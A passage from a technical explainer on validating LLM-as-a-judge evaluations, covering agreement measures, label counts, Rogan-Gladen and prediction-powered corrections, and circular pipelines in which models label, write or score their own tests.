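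The experts can therefore divide the cases among themselves, but each case still needs labels from at least two people, because the test measures agreement between people. With 100 cases and two labels per case, three experts would each provide about 67 labels, instead of 100 if they all labelled every case. Neither test would work for the COBOL ratings that Fandina and colleagues used, since only one expert rated each piece of code.

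### When both verdicts are defensible

Experts sometimes disagree because the question has more than one reasonable answer. If the retailer's policy allows returns within 30 days but doesn't specify whether to count from purchase or delivery, accepting a kettle returned 32 days after purchase could be right or wrong. When an expert has to choose "pass" or "fail", the label won't show that the other answer was also acceptable.

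Counting agreement on ambiguous cases can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Suppose ten of the 50 held-out answers could reasonably pass or fail, and the expert passes all ten. Judge X gets 34 of the 40 clear cases right and also passes the ten ambiguous ones, so it agrees with the expert on 44 cases, or 88%. Judge Y gets 38 of the clear cases right but fails the ten ambiguous ones, so it agrees on only 76%. The team would choose X, although X makes six mistakes on the clear cases and Y makes two.

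Raters can consider more than one label reasonable for the same case, a problem known as rating indeterminacy. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking raters for every label they consider reasonable, which it calls a response set. For each case, the evaluator calculates the share of raters who would accept "pass" and the share who would accept "fail", which can add up to more than one. The evaluator calculates the same two shares across repeated runs of the judge, then adds up the squared differences between the human and judge shares. If the shares are 0.8 and 0.5 for people and 0.9 and 0.3 for the judge, the result is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The best judge is the one with the smallest average result over all the cases.

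One study tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. It compared agreement with forced labels, where human raters must pick one answer, and with response sets, where they can pick every answer they find reasonable. For each measure of agreement, the study selected the judge with the best score and checked how well it did at a practical task, such as deciding which answers to block. Judges selected using forced labels did as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets. On toxic comments, the judge that ranked second worst against forced labels ranked best against response sets.

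The size of the effect is uncertain because the existing datasets contained only forced human labels. Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets, varying how often a person who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They based the range on the models' behaviour, which varied widely. On one task, rating the fluency of summaries, the estimated chance that a judge who chose the unfavourable label would also accept the favourable one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. If people are more consistent than this, forced labels will do less harm.

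They also prove that no analysis of forced labels alone can recover the response sets unless the instructions tell raters what to do with unclear cases. The retailer can fix this most easily before labelling starts, for example by specifying that the 30 days run from delivery, or by adding a third label, "either is acceptable". If the labels already exist, its experts could relabel a subset with response sets. In the simulations, using 100 cases with both kinds of label worked almost as well for choosing judges as using full response sets.

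### Re-examining only the disagreements

Reviewing the expert labels only where the judge disagrees with them can raise the agreement score but never lower it. Some of these differences will be the experts' mistakes, and correcting them can turn disagreements into agreements. Cases where the judge and the experts were wrong in the same way are not reviewed, so they still count as agreements.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested whether models would write code for impossible requests, such as using a software package that doesn't exist. They had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 6,137 responses, labelled 138 of them without seeing its verdicts, and then re-examined every case where they and the judge disagreed. Agreement was then 94%, with a kappa of 0.91. The original agreement was at most 94% and could have been a good deal lower. The judge may still be very good, since it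 had a note explaining why each request was impossible.

The retailer's judge and experts disagree on nine of the 50 cases. If the experts reviewed only those nine and changed four of their labels to match the judge, agreement would rise from 82% to 90%. A review of all 50 might also find two cases on which the judge and the experts agreed because both had missed the same rule. Correcting those labels too would bring agreement down to 43 of 50, or 86%. The experts should review every case or a random sample, without seeing which verdict came from the judge.

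*Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used a better design to check a judge of financial calculations. DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers then labelled those 252, plus 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either judge's verdict.

Disagreements made up half of this labelled sample but only 8.4% of the 3,000 responses, so the two groups needed different weights. The researcher sided with DeepSeek on about 60% of the disagreements. The published totals imply that the researcher also accepted about 94% of the verdicts the two judges shared. DeepSeek's overall agreement with the researcher was therefore

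0.084 × 0.60 + 0.916 × 0.94 ≈ 0.91

A plain average over the 504 labels would have given only 77%. Ye and colleagues report 91.4%, with a kappa of 0.83.

Labelling the shared verdicts exposed errors that a check of the disagreements alone would have missed. The researcher rejected about 6% of the shared verdicts, or roughly 5% of all responses, and these made up more than half of DeepSeek's errors. The design still relies on one person's labels, so it can't reveal mistakes that this person and the judge both made.

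The study also shows that judges with similar agreement rates can produce different final scores. Claude agreed with the researcher 90.0% of the time, almost as often as DeepSeek. But Claude tended to accept wrong answers and DeepSeek tended to reject right ones, and switching from DeepSeek to Claude raised the target models' scores by four to 15 points. The study's significant comparisons between models held up with either judge, but a team that needed an absolute pass rate would have gotten quite different results depending on the judge.

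### How many labels are enough

An agreement of 82% on 50 cases has a 95% interval of about 69% to 90%. With more labels, the interval narrows slowly:

| Held-out cases | Cases in agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41 (82%) | 69% to 90% |
| 100 | 82 (82%) | 73% to 88% |
| 200 | 164 (82%) | 76% to 87% |
| 400 | 328 (82%) | 78% to 85% |

Sensitivity and specificity are more useful but less certain, because each depends on only half of the cases. The judge's sensitivity is 0.92, with an interval of about 0.75 to 0.98, and its specificity is 0.72, with an interval of about 0.52 to 0.86. If its specificity were 0.52, the judge would pass nearly half of all bad answers. The approximate interval for its kappa is 0.43 to 0.85, so the retailer can't be sure that the judge meets the 0.61 threshold.

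Choosing between two judges takes more labels than people often expect, because only the cases on which they differ provide evidence. If two judges differ on ten of the 50 cases, one must be right on at least nine of those ten for the difference to be statistically significant. An eight-to-two split could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

The retailer could add cases by writing variants of its held-out seeds and asking the experts to label them blind. This is legitimate because the judge hasn't seen those families, but the design effect applies here too. With four cases in each of the 50 families and a within-family correlation of 0.5, the 200 cases would be equivalent to about 80 independent ones.

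Comparing two target models takes still more labels, because a judge may be more lenient with one model's answers than with the other's. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends at least 30 human labels for each model, with experts labelling both models' answers to the same questions. That minimum is for correcting the judge's scores, and it gives only a rough estimate of agreement. If the judge agreed with the experts on 25 of the 30 labels, the confidence interval for its agreement on that model's answers would run from about 66% to 93%.

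## Correcting a score for the judge's known errors

The retailer's target model has answered the questions in all 1,000 variants, and the judge passes 60% of the answers. On the held-out cases, it passed 28% of the bad answers and failed 8% of the good ones, so the true pass rate is probably not 60%. If the same error rates hold for the variants, the retailer can use them to calculate the pass rate the experts would have given from the judge's score.

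### Working back from 60% to 50%

The correction rearranges the earlier formula for the pass rate a judge reports:

judged pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

judged pass rate = J × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judged pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

For the retailer, the corrected score is (0.60 + 0.72 − 1) / 0.64 = 0.50. If 50 of 100 answers are good, the judge passes 46 of the good ones and 14 of the bad ones. That is 60 in total, which matches the observed pass rate of 0.60.

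Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges and point out that the same judge can overstate one target model's score and understate another's. For the retailer's judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of about 78%. The raw score is too high for target models below that rate and too low for those above it, so a model with a true rate of 90% would score only 85.6%.

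The formula can also produce impossible results. A judged pass rate of 25% would give the retailer an estimated true rate of about −5%, because this judge is expected to pass 28% of answers even if they are all bad. Lee and colleagues cut such results off at 0% or 100%. A result far outside that range suggests the judge's error rates on the calibration cases don't apply to the answers it is scoring.

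### The margin of error

The corrected score is uncertain because the retailer has only a sample of test cases and has estimated the judge's error rates from a few labels. Lee and colleagues combine these sources in one formula:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the judged pass rate on n test cases, θ is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good calibration cases. The first term accounts for the choice of test cases, the second for error in specificity, and the third for error in sensitivity.

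If the retailer had unlimited variants, the first term would disappear. With 25 bad and 25 good calibration cases, the other two terms are about 0.0020 and 0.0007. Dividing their sum by 0.64² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.082, or a 95% margin of about 16 points. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates alone therefore gives the true pass rate a 95% interval of 34% to 66%.

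The actual variants add to this uncertainty. The margin would be 17 points if the retailer counted them as 1,000 separate cases, but it rises to about 22 points if they are counted as 95 independent cases to allow for the similarity within seed families. Lee and colleagues also give an adjusted interval for small samples, which adds a few imaginary cases to each count. For the retailer, this interval runs from about 25% to 73%.

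If the true rate is 50%, correcting the score does not reduce its typical error. The uncorrected score is ten points too high on average but varies less from sample to sample, so both scores have a root-mean-square error of about 11 points. Correcting still helps because the wider interval reflects the actual uncertainty. Without the correction, the retailer would report 60% with a margin of ten points, and more variants would only narrow that interval around the wrong number.

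Lee and colleagues tested their intervals in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true rates, with 1,000 test cases and 200 calibration cases. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at the few true rates where the judge's errors cancel. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models tested.

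### Dividing the labels between good and bad cases

A team can sometimes choose how many good and bad cases to put in its calibration set. It should use more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, for example ten cases of each kind, and then aiming for

bad cases / good cases ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(judge's error rate on bad cases / its error rate on good cases)

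If the judge passes most of the target model's answers, most of them are probably good, so sensitivity matters more than specificity. If the judge makes many more mistakes on bad cases, the rule allocates more labels to them.

With the small-sample adjustment, the rule gives the retailer 26 bad cases and 24 good ones, so its even split is fine. For a target model with a judged pass rate of 85%, the rule would give 11 bad cases and 39 good ones, which would cut the part of the margin due to calibration from about 15 points to 13. Nobody knows whether a case is good until an expert has labelled it, so the retailer may have to label extra cases to get the right mix.

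### When expert labels alone do better

The retailer could also spend its 50 expert labels in a simpler way. It could draw 50 of the target model's answers at random, have experts label them, and report the share that pass. If half are good, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 / 50) ≈ 14 points

This is narrower than the 16 points from the Rogan-Gladen correction, even with unlimited variants. The judge's verdicts on the extra answers don't make up for the uncertainty in its error rates.

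Lee and colleagues calculate that, when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction does better only if both are above about 85% and the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The correction can still save labels over time if the judge's error rates stay the same from one target model to the next. The retailer can then reuse one calibration set for every new model, whereas labelling the answers directly takes 50 new labels each time.

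### Prediction-powered inference

If the experts label a random sample of the target model's answers, the retailer can combine their labels with the judge's verdicts on the rest. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) calculates the judge's pass rate minus the experts' on the labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the other answers. The retailer doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

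Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge's verdicts count:

estimate = experts' pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

At λ = 0 the estimate ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives the original PPI. The best value is

λ = covariance of the experts' and judge's verdicts / [(1 + labelled cases / unlabelled cases) × variance of the judge's verdicts]

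This weight shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the method is essentially never worse than using the expert labels alone.

Suppose the retailer's experts pass 50% of a random sample of 50 answers, and the judge passes 60% of the same sample and 64% of a very large number of other answers. The judge's pass rates suggest that the sample was slightly worse than average, and the methods differ in how much they adjust for that four-point gap. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the Rogan-Gladen correction fits the same formula with λ = 1/J, which is 1.56 here.

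| Method | λ | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | 50.0% | ±13.9 points |
| PPI++ | 0.67 | 52.7% | ±10.5 points |
| PPI | 1 | 54.0% | ±11.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.56 | 56.3% | ±16.1 points |

The margins assume a true rate of 50%. Part of the four-point gap comes from sampling error in the 50 cases. The Rogan-Gladen correction multiplies that error by 1.56, and PPI++ reduces it.

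Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples when the labelled cases are a random sample of the answers being scored. For pass/fail labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method that makes no further assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimation itself, and has a version for judges whose accuracy varies across the test set.

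The sample must be random because Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. The retailer's 50 held-out cases don't meet this condition, because experts wrote both the questions and the answers. A sample balanced to contain equal numbers of good and bad answers wouldn't meet it either, unless the calculation weighted the cases to undo the balancing.

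### Choosing the number of labels in advance

Most teams label as many cases as they can afford and only then find out how precise the result is. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the choice as a two-stage sampling problem, as in a clinical study. The judge rates all N answers, and experts rate a random subset of n. The design starts from n*, the number of expert labels the team would need without a judge, and from R², the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and the experts'. Rearranging Kim's variance equation gives the number of labels needed:

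n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²)]

In Kim's example, a team wants the precision that 200 expert labels would give, and its judge has an R² of 0.70. If the judge rates 2,000 answers, experts need to label only 65. However many answers the judge rates, experts must label at least n* × (1 − R²), which here is 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60.

The retailer's judge is weaker, with an R² of about 0.43 on the held-out cases. With 2,000 judged answers, the retailer would need about 120 expert labels to match the precision of 200 expert labels alone. But those 2,000 answers have to be independent, and the retailer's 1,000 variants are equivalent to only 95 independent cases. Even labelling all of them would not give the precision of 200 independent cases, so the retailer would need more seeds.

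The calculation also depends on how accurately the pilot study estimates R². With 50 pilot cases, a rough 95% interval for the retailer's R² runs from 0.21 to 0.62, so the retailer might need anywhere from about 80 to 160 labels. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R².

Teams can get by with slightly fewer labels if they label more answers where the judge is least reliable. In one of Kim's examples, a judge rates two groups of 500 answers, with an R² of 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The best plan uses 94 labels, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 labels to reach the same precision. A bad split, with 150 labels in the first group and 45 in the second, would take 195.

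### A limit on the savings

A better judge means fewer labels are needed, but for the strongest target models there may be no better judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, considered a judge that agrees with the true labels no more often than the target model answers correctly. They proved that with such a judge, no unbiased method that uses a random sample of labels can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge scores.

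The proof first shows that, for pass/fail scores, any such method can multiply the value of each label by at most 1 / (1 − R²). It then shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the target model, R² can't exceed one half, so the factor can't exceed two.

If the target model's true pass rate were 90%, for example, the retailer's judge would agree with the experts on 90% of the model's answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge would fail 72 of the 900 good ones and 72 of the 100 bad ones. Half of its "fail" verdicts would then be wrong, so its verdicts would be weak evidence of which answers were bad. The factor is 1.43, which makes 50 labels worth about 71. At a true pass rate of 50%, the same judge makes them worth about 87.

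Dorner and colleagues measured the possible reduction in labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench. For pass/fail scores, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but not above two when the target model was stronger than the judge. The models in these experiments are now old, but the proof depends only on how accurate the judge is compared with the target model, so it applies to newer models too.

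The limit doesn't apply if judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the target model, the maximum factor rises from two to four. The retailer's judge may have this advantage, because its prompt contains the experts' rules and examples, and checking an answer against a 30-day limit is easier than handling the whole conversation.

Dorner and colleagues also show that uncorrected scores can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose several models answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each gets everything right that the judge gets right, plus some more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, the ranking comes out exactly backwards, because every extra correct answer contradicts the key.

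### When the variants differ from the seeds

So far, the retailer has assumed that the judge has the same error rate on good answers among the variants as among the held-out cases, and likewise for bad answers. Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan-Gladen correction partly because it needs only this assumption. The share of good answers can differ between the calibration set and the test set.

This is an advantage over PPI. Suppose the target model's true pass rate is 80%, while half of the held-out answers are good. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it would pass 79.2% of the target model's answers, and the Rogan-Gladen correction would recover the true 80%. If the retailer wrongly used its held-out cases as the labelled sample, PPI would give about 69% and PPI++ about 63%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where only the Rogan-Gladen correction remained unbiased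 as they moved the share of good calibration cases away from the true rate of 50%.

But the judge may not be equally accurate on the variants. The experts' bad answers may contain plain mistakes, such as accepting a return after 40 days. In the variants, the return might come after 31 days, or the customer might mention several dates. The judge could also be more lenient with answers from a model related to it. Suppose its specificity is therefore 0.52 on the variants instead of 0.72, with the same sensitivity. The judged pass rate of 60% then corresponds to a true rate of

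(0.60 + 0.52 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.52 − 1) ≈ 27%

The retailer doesn't know about the change, so its correction still gives 50%, which is 23 points too high. More held-out cases of the same kind would make the retailer confident in this wrong answer, because 500 good and 500 bad ones would shrink the calibration part of the margin to less than four points.

Running the judge on more variants wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a judged pass rate of 60% can result from a specificity of 0.72 and a true pass rate of 50%, or from a specificity of 0.52 and a true pass rate of 27%. Afrin and Shihab prove a similar result for judges that output probabilities: without further assumptions, no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task using only labelled cases from an old task and unlabelled cases from the new one.

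A few labels from the new task are more useful than many from a different one. Afrin and Shihab tested statistical maps on 1,176 transfers from one task to another, such as from mathematics to summarising. Maps fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for a simple map fitted on 16 labels from the new task. The difference in accuracy between the two tasks poorly predicted this harm, so similar accuracy doesn't make it safe to skip the new labels.

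For the retailer, this means having experts label some of the target model's answers to the variants. If the true rate were 27%, the experts would pass only about 14 of 50 randomly chosen answers, few enough to show that 50% was wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for different kinds of answer, such as short and long ones, when the kind of answer affects the judge. The retailer could estimate separate rates for paraphrases and for variants that change a decisive fact, but 50 labels spread over five kinds of variant leave only ten for each.

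### Sharing error rates between two models

The same problem can arise when a team compares two target models but has calibration labels for only one. Fiedler tested this on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The target models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Each judge received a model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the benchmark's answer key.

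On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma 3. These are the estimates of that lead, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
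| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores already favoured the wrong model. Applying Qwen's error rates across models made the mistake about twice as large or more, and the resulting intervals clearly excluded the true value.

The cause was mainly sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Its specificity was low for both, at 0.395 for Qwen and 0.348 for Gemma 3. It passed 69.9% of all Gemma 3's answers, and with Qwen's error rates the correction gives

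(0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / (0.988 + 0.395 − 1) ≈ 25%

for a model that was right 76.6% of the time. A judge that really passed nearly every correct answer, and 60% of the wrong ones, would report 69.9% only for a very weak model.

Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake but left the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the right winner with the same number of labels as the shared correction, but it overstated the winner's lead. With judges this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled questions, so an unlucky split between labelled and unlabelled questions may explain the overstatement.

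Lee and colleagues' claim is consistent with Fiedler's result. They are right that the correction tolerates a different share of good answers, and they acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt could change the judge's error rates. In Fiedler's test the error rates did change, although the judge, its instructions and the questions were the same for both models. Using the same judge and prompt is therefore not enough to justify applying the same error rates to different models.

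### J as a warning sign

Fiedler recommends two checks before trusting a corrected score. The first is the size of J. The correction divides by J, so a smaller J magnifies any error in the judged pass rate or the error rates. In the biology test, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, with an interval that included zero. The second check is the difference in J between the target models. In this test it was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, which was clear evidence against using the same error rates for both models.

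A shared correction can mislead even when both checks pass. On mathematics questions, the two target models were almost equally accurate. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, their J values were 0.64 and 0.67, and the interval for the difference included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

Fiedler's formula for the error explains how this can happen. If a team borrows error rates from another model, the corrected score is off by

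[true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity] / borrowed J

J adds sensitivity and specificity, so opposite changes in the two can cancel out. If the retailer's judge were ten points less sensitive to one model's good answers and ten points more specific on its bad ones, both rates would be 0.82 and J would still be 0.64, but the corrected score would be about 16 points too low. In the mathematics test, Gemma 4 31B was about four points less sensitive for Gemma 3 than for Qwen and one point more specific. The formula gives an error of about five points, close to what Fiedler observed. Evaluators should therefore compare each rate across models, as well as J.

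The difference between two raw scores can also be right by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large scored the two models at 72% and 70%, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. Both scores were about 39 points too high, so the difference between them was nearly correct.

All these checks require labels. If the judge's specificity fell from 0.72 on the held-out cases to 0.52 on the variants, J would fall by 0.20. With 25 good and 25 bad labels in each set, the interval for that change would run from about −0.50 to +0.10, which includes zero even though the corrected score would be 23 points wrong. The retailer would need more than twice as many labels in each set to expect to detect the change.

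If the experts label a random sample of each target model's answers to the variants, the retailer can use those labels for PPI++, which doesn't depend on error rates from the seeds or from another model. That would remove much of the reason for sharing error rates.

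## How the pipeline becomes circular

The retailer's corrections work only if people judged the answers for themselves. If a model supplies the labels, the formulas still produce numbers, but those numbers may no longer depend on whether the answers are right.

To check for circularity, the retailer can list what each number it plans to report depends on, and ask whether a mistake in any of those things could lower the number. Suppose the same model is both generator and judge, and it wrongly treats sale items as excluded from the retailer's one-year rule for faulty goods. It generates 60 variants in which the answer accepts the return of a faulty sale item, and labels them all "fail". When it later judges those variants, it fails all 60. The retailer counts 60 agreements, although every label and every verdict is wrong.

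If a developer then taught the judge the correct rule, its agreement with the 1,000 variant labels would fall by six points, so that agreement is poor evidence that the judge is good. By contrast, if an expert has passed a held-out answer about a faulty sale item, the judge loses a point on that case until it learns the rule.

A pipeline can therefore produce some circular numbers and some sound ones:

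| Loop | Number it inflates | Number that survives |
|---|---|---|
| A model labels the cases used to validate the judge | The judge's agreement with those labels | Its agreement with labels that experts gave blind |
| One model writes the cases and scores the answers | That model's own score and rank | The order of unrelated models that differ clearly in quality |
| The target model learned from the judge or a relative of it | The target model's pass rate and its lead over rivals | The pass rate experts give a random sample of its answers |
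| People approve labels that a model proposed | The model's apparent accuracy and the reviewers' agreement | Labels people gave before seeing the proposal |
| A team revises the judge until it agrees with the test | Agreement on that test | Agreement on new cases |

Earlier sections gave figures for the last two loops. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the labellers had seen its suggestions, and choosing the best-scoring of 20 equally good prompts on 50 cases made accuracy look about ten points higher than it was.

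Loops can also combine, which can make even an unrelated judge circular. Suppose the judge is a different model and gets all 60 faulty sale items right. Reviewers check the generator's labels and correct 19 of the 60, about the share of rule-breaking errors that people caught in the greenhouse-gas experiment. The developer sees the judge contradict the other 41 labels, which the reviewers had approved, and adds a rule that excludes sale items. The judge now fails all 60 answers. It gains 41 matches with the approved labels and loses 19, so its agreement with them rises by 2.2 points while its true accuracy falls by six.

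### When a model supplies the answer key

In the simplest loop, which needs no judge, a model writes questions and an answer key, then takes its own test. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *SILENCER* that this raises scores on average whenever models differ in how they answer.

Suppose model A answers "pass" to a question 90% of the time and model B does so 30% of the time. If A also writes the key, its answer matches its own label 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. B matches its own label 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of the time, so the average is 70%. If each model writes the other's key instead, they match only 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of the time, and none of these rates depends on which answer is correct.

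The general proof shows that, averaged over a group of models, self-labelling never gives lower accuracy than labels from a randomly chosen member of the group. An individual model may not gain, however. For example, a model that answers "pass" 60% of the time would match its own labels 52% of the time and A's labels 58% of the time.

Some tests are harder than others, so to measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models on the same test. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on a human-written test. If a model scores 84% on its own test and the reference models average 70%, its ratio is 1.20. If it scores 66% on the human-written test and the reference models average 60%, its ratio is 1.10, so its self-bias is 0.10.

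Across seven models, the average self-bias was 0.103 on mathematics and 0.058 on language understanding. Some models had a negative bias on nearly every generated test, apparently because they had seen the human test questions in training, which raised the baseline.

Yuan and colleagues then changed one ingredient at a time. They had a model reword human questions, choose the questions, or write the labels for human questions:

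| Source of bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Wrong labels accounted for 67% of the three effects combined in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The model gave a wrong label and later made the same mistake when answering. This is fairly good news for the retailer, because experts can correct labels more easily than they can remove a model's style from 1,000 variants. The figure for the choice of questions is less certain than the others, because OpenAI's o3-mini replaced the human annotators for that measurement.

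Their remedy, also called Silencer, uses several generators. Each one draws on a pooled list of topics from all of them, a randomly chosen generator rewords each question, and the model that wrote a label reconsiders it after seeing the other models' answers and reasons. An algorithm then combines the tests:

1. Give every generator's test equal weight and calculate each model's weighted average score.
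2. Measure how closely the scores on each test correlate with those averages.
3. Give more weight to the tests with higher correlations, and repeat until the weights settle.
4. Draw questions from each test in proportion to its weight.

Across three tasks and two ways of generating tests, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. The correlation with scores on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. These improvements required about 30% more tokens.

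Most of the improvement came from pooling the tests. With one of the generation methods, changing the topics, wording and labels reduced self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling then cut it to 0.022, and applying the weights reduced it to 0.014. This makes sense because a model that wrote only a third of the questions has an advantage on only that third, while its rivals have advantages on the rest.

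Pooling removes favouritism more than it removes mistakes. The share of labels that o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. If most of the generators wrongly treated sale items as excluded from the one-year rule, their tests would agree with one another, and the algorithm would give those tests the most weight. Silencer could therefore make a comparison of target models much fairer but still give the retailer the wrong pass rate.

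### When one model writes the test and scores it

When answers are open-ended, a model can also improve its own results by acting as the scorer. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used translation to separate the two roles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three then translated every text into English, and the model that had written a text scored its translations from 1 to 6.

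Xu and colleagues converted the scores into ranks for each text, where 1 is best, and averaged them. Each model put itself first:

| Model being ranked | On Gemini's test | On GPT-4.1's test | On Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

The self-bias measure is the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two models give it. For Claude that is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78) / 2 = −0.55, and a negative number means the model favours itself.

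They isolated the effect of writing the test by scoring with an independent translation metric, and the effect of scoring by using human-written texts.

| The model's role | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Scores the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because all three models were significantly more biased when they both wrote and scored than when they only wrote. The middle row makes this less clear, because Gemini and GPT-4.1 were slightly more biased when scoring human texts than when doing both jobs, and only Claude's bias was clearly largest when it did both. The human texts were also different, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. It is safer to conclude that both roles cause bias and that scoring probably causes more of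 it.

A model can gain from writing a test even when it doesn't score the test itself. If it writes a reference translation along with the text, it tends to produce text that it can translate. If it writes only the text, it still repeats its own habits. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating the same phrase, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. When the models translated Gemini's repetitive Bemba texts, Gemini removed the repetition somewhat more often than the others did: it survived in 81% of Gemini's translations, 87% of GPT-4.1's and 95% of Claude's. Keeping only the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts reduced the bias from writing the test, but didn't eliminate it for Gemini or GPT-4.1.

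The effect was much weaker when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. Xu and colleagues also tested chatbot questions in English and Korean, and describe the self-bias there as near zero. That holds for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's was about −0.21 in both languages, almost the same as its −0.22 in Bemba. A retailer with English-speaking customers is probably at less risk from this loop, but it shouldn't assume that its chosen model is unbiased.

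The measure can also mislead because it uses the other two models' judgments as the truth, and those models favour themselves too. Suppose three translators are equally good and only two are biased. Those two will rank the third below themselves, so the third will appear biased for ranking itself higher than they do, even though it is fair. The experiment is strong evidence of self-bias in the group, but weaker evidence of how much each model has.

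The three models largely agreed on how to rank models other than themselves. All three placed Gemma 3 27B above Mistral Large and Mistral Large above Qwen3 32B, with similar average ranks, apart from GPT-4.1's bias involving Qwen3. The retailer can still use a test written and scored by one model to find the best of several clearly different outside models, as long as none of them is that model or related to it.

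### When the target model learned from the judge

A target model can be related to the judge without being the same model. Developers often train small models on answers written by larger ones, and the small models pick up the larger ones' habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours a model trained on the judge's own answers.

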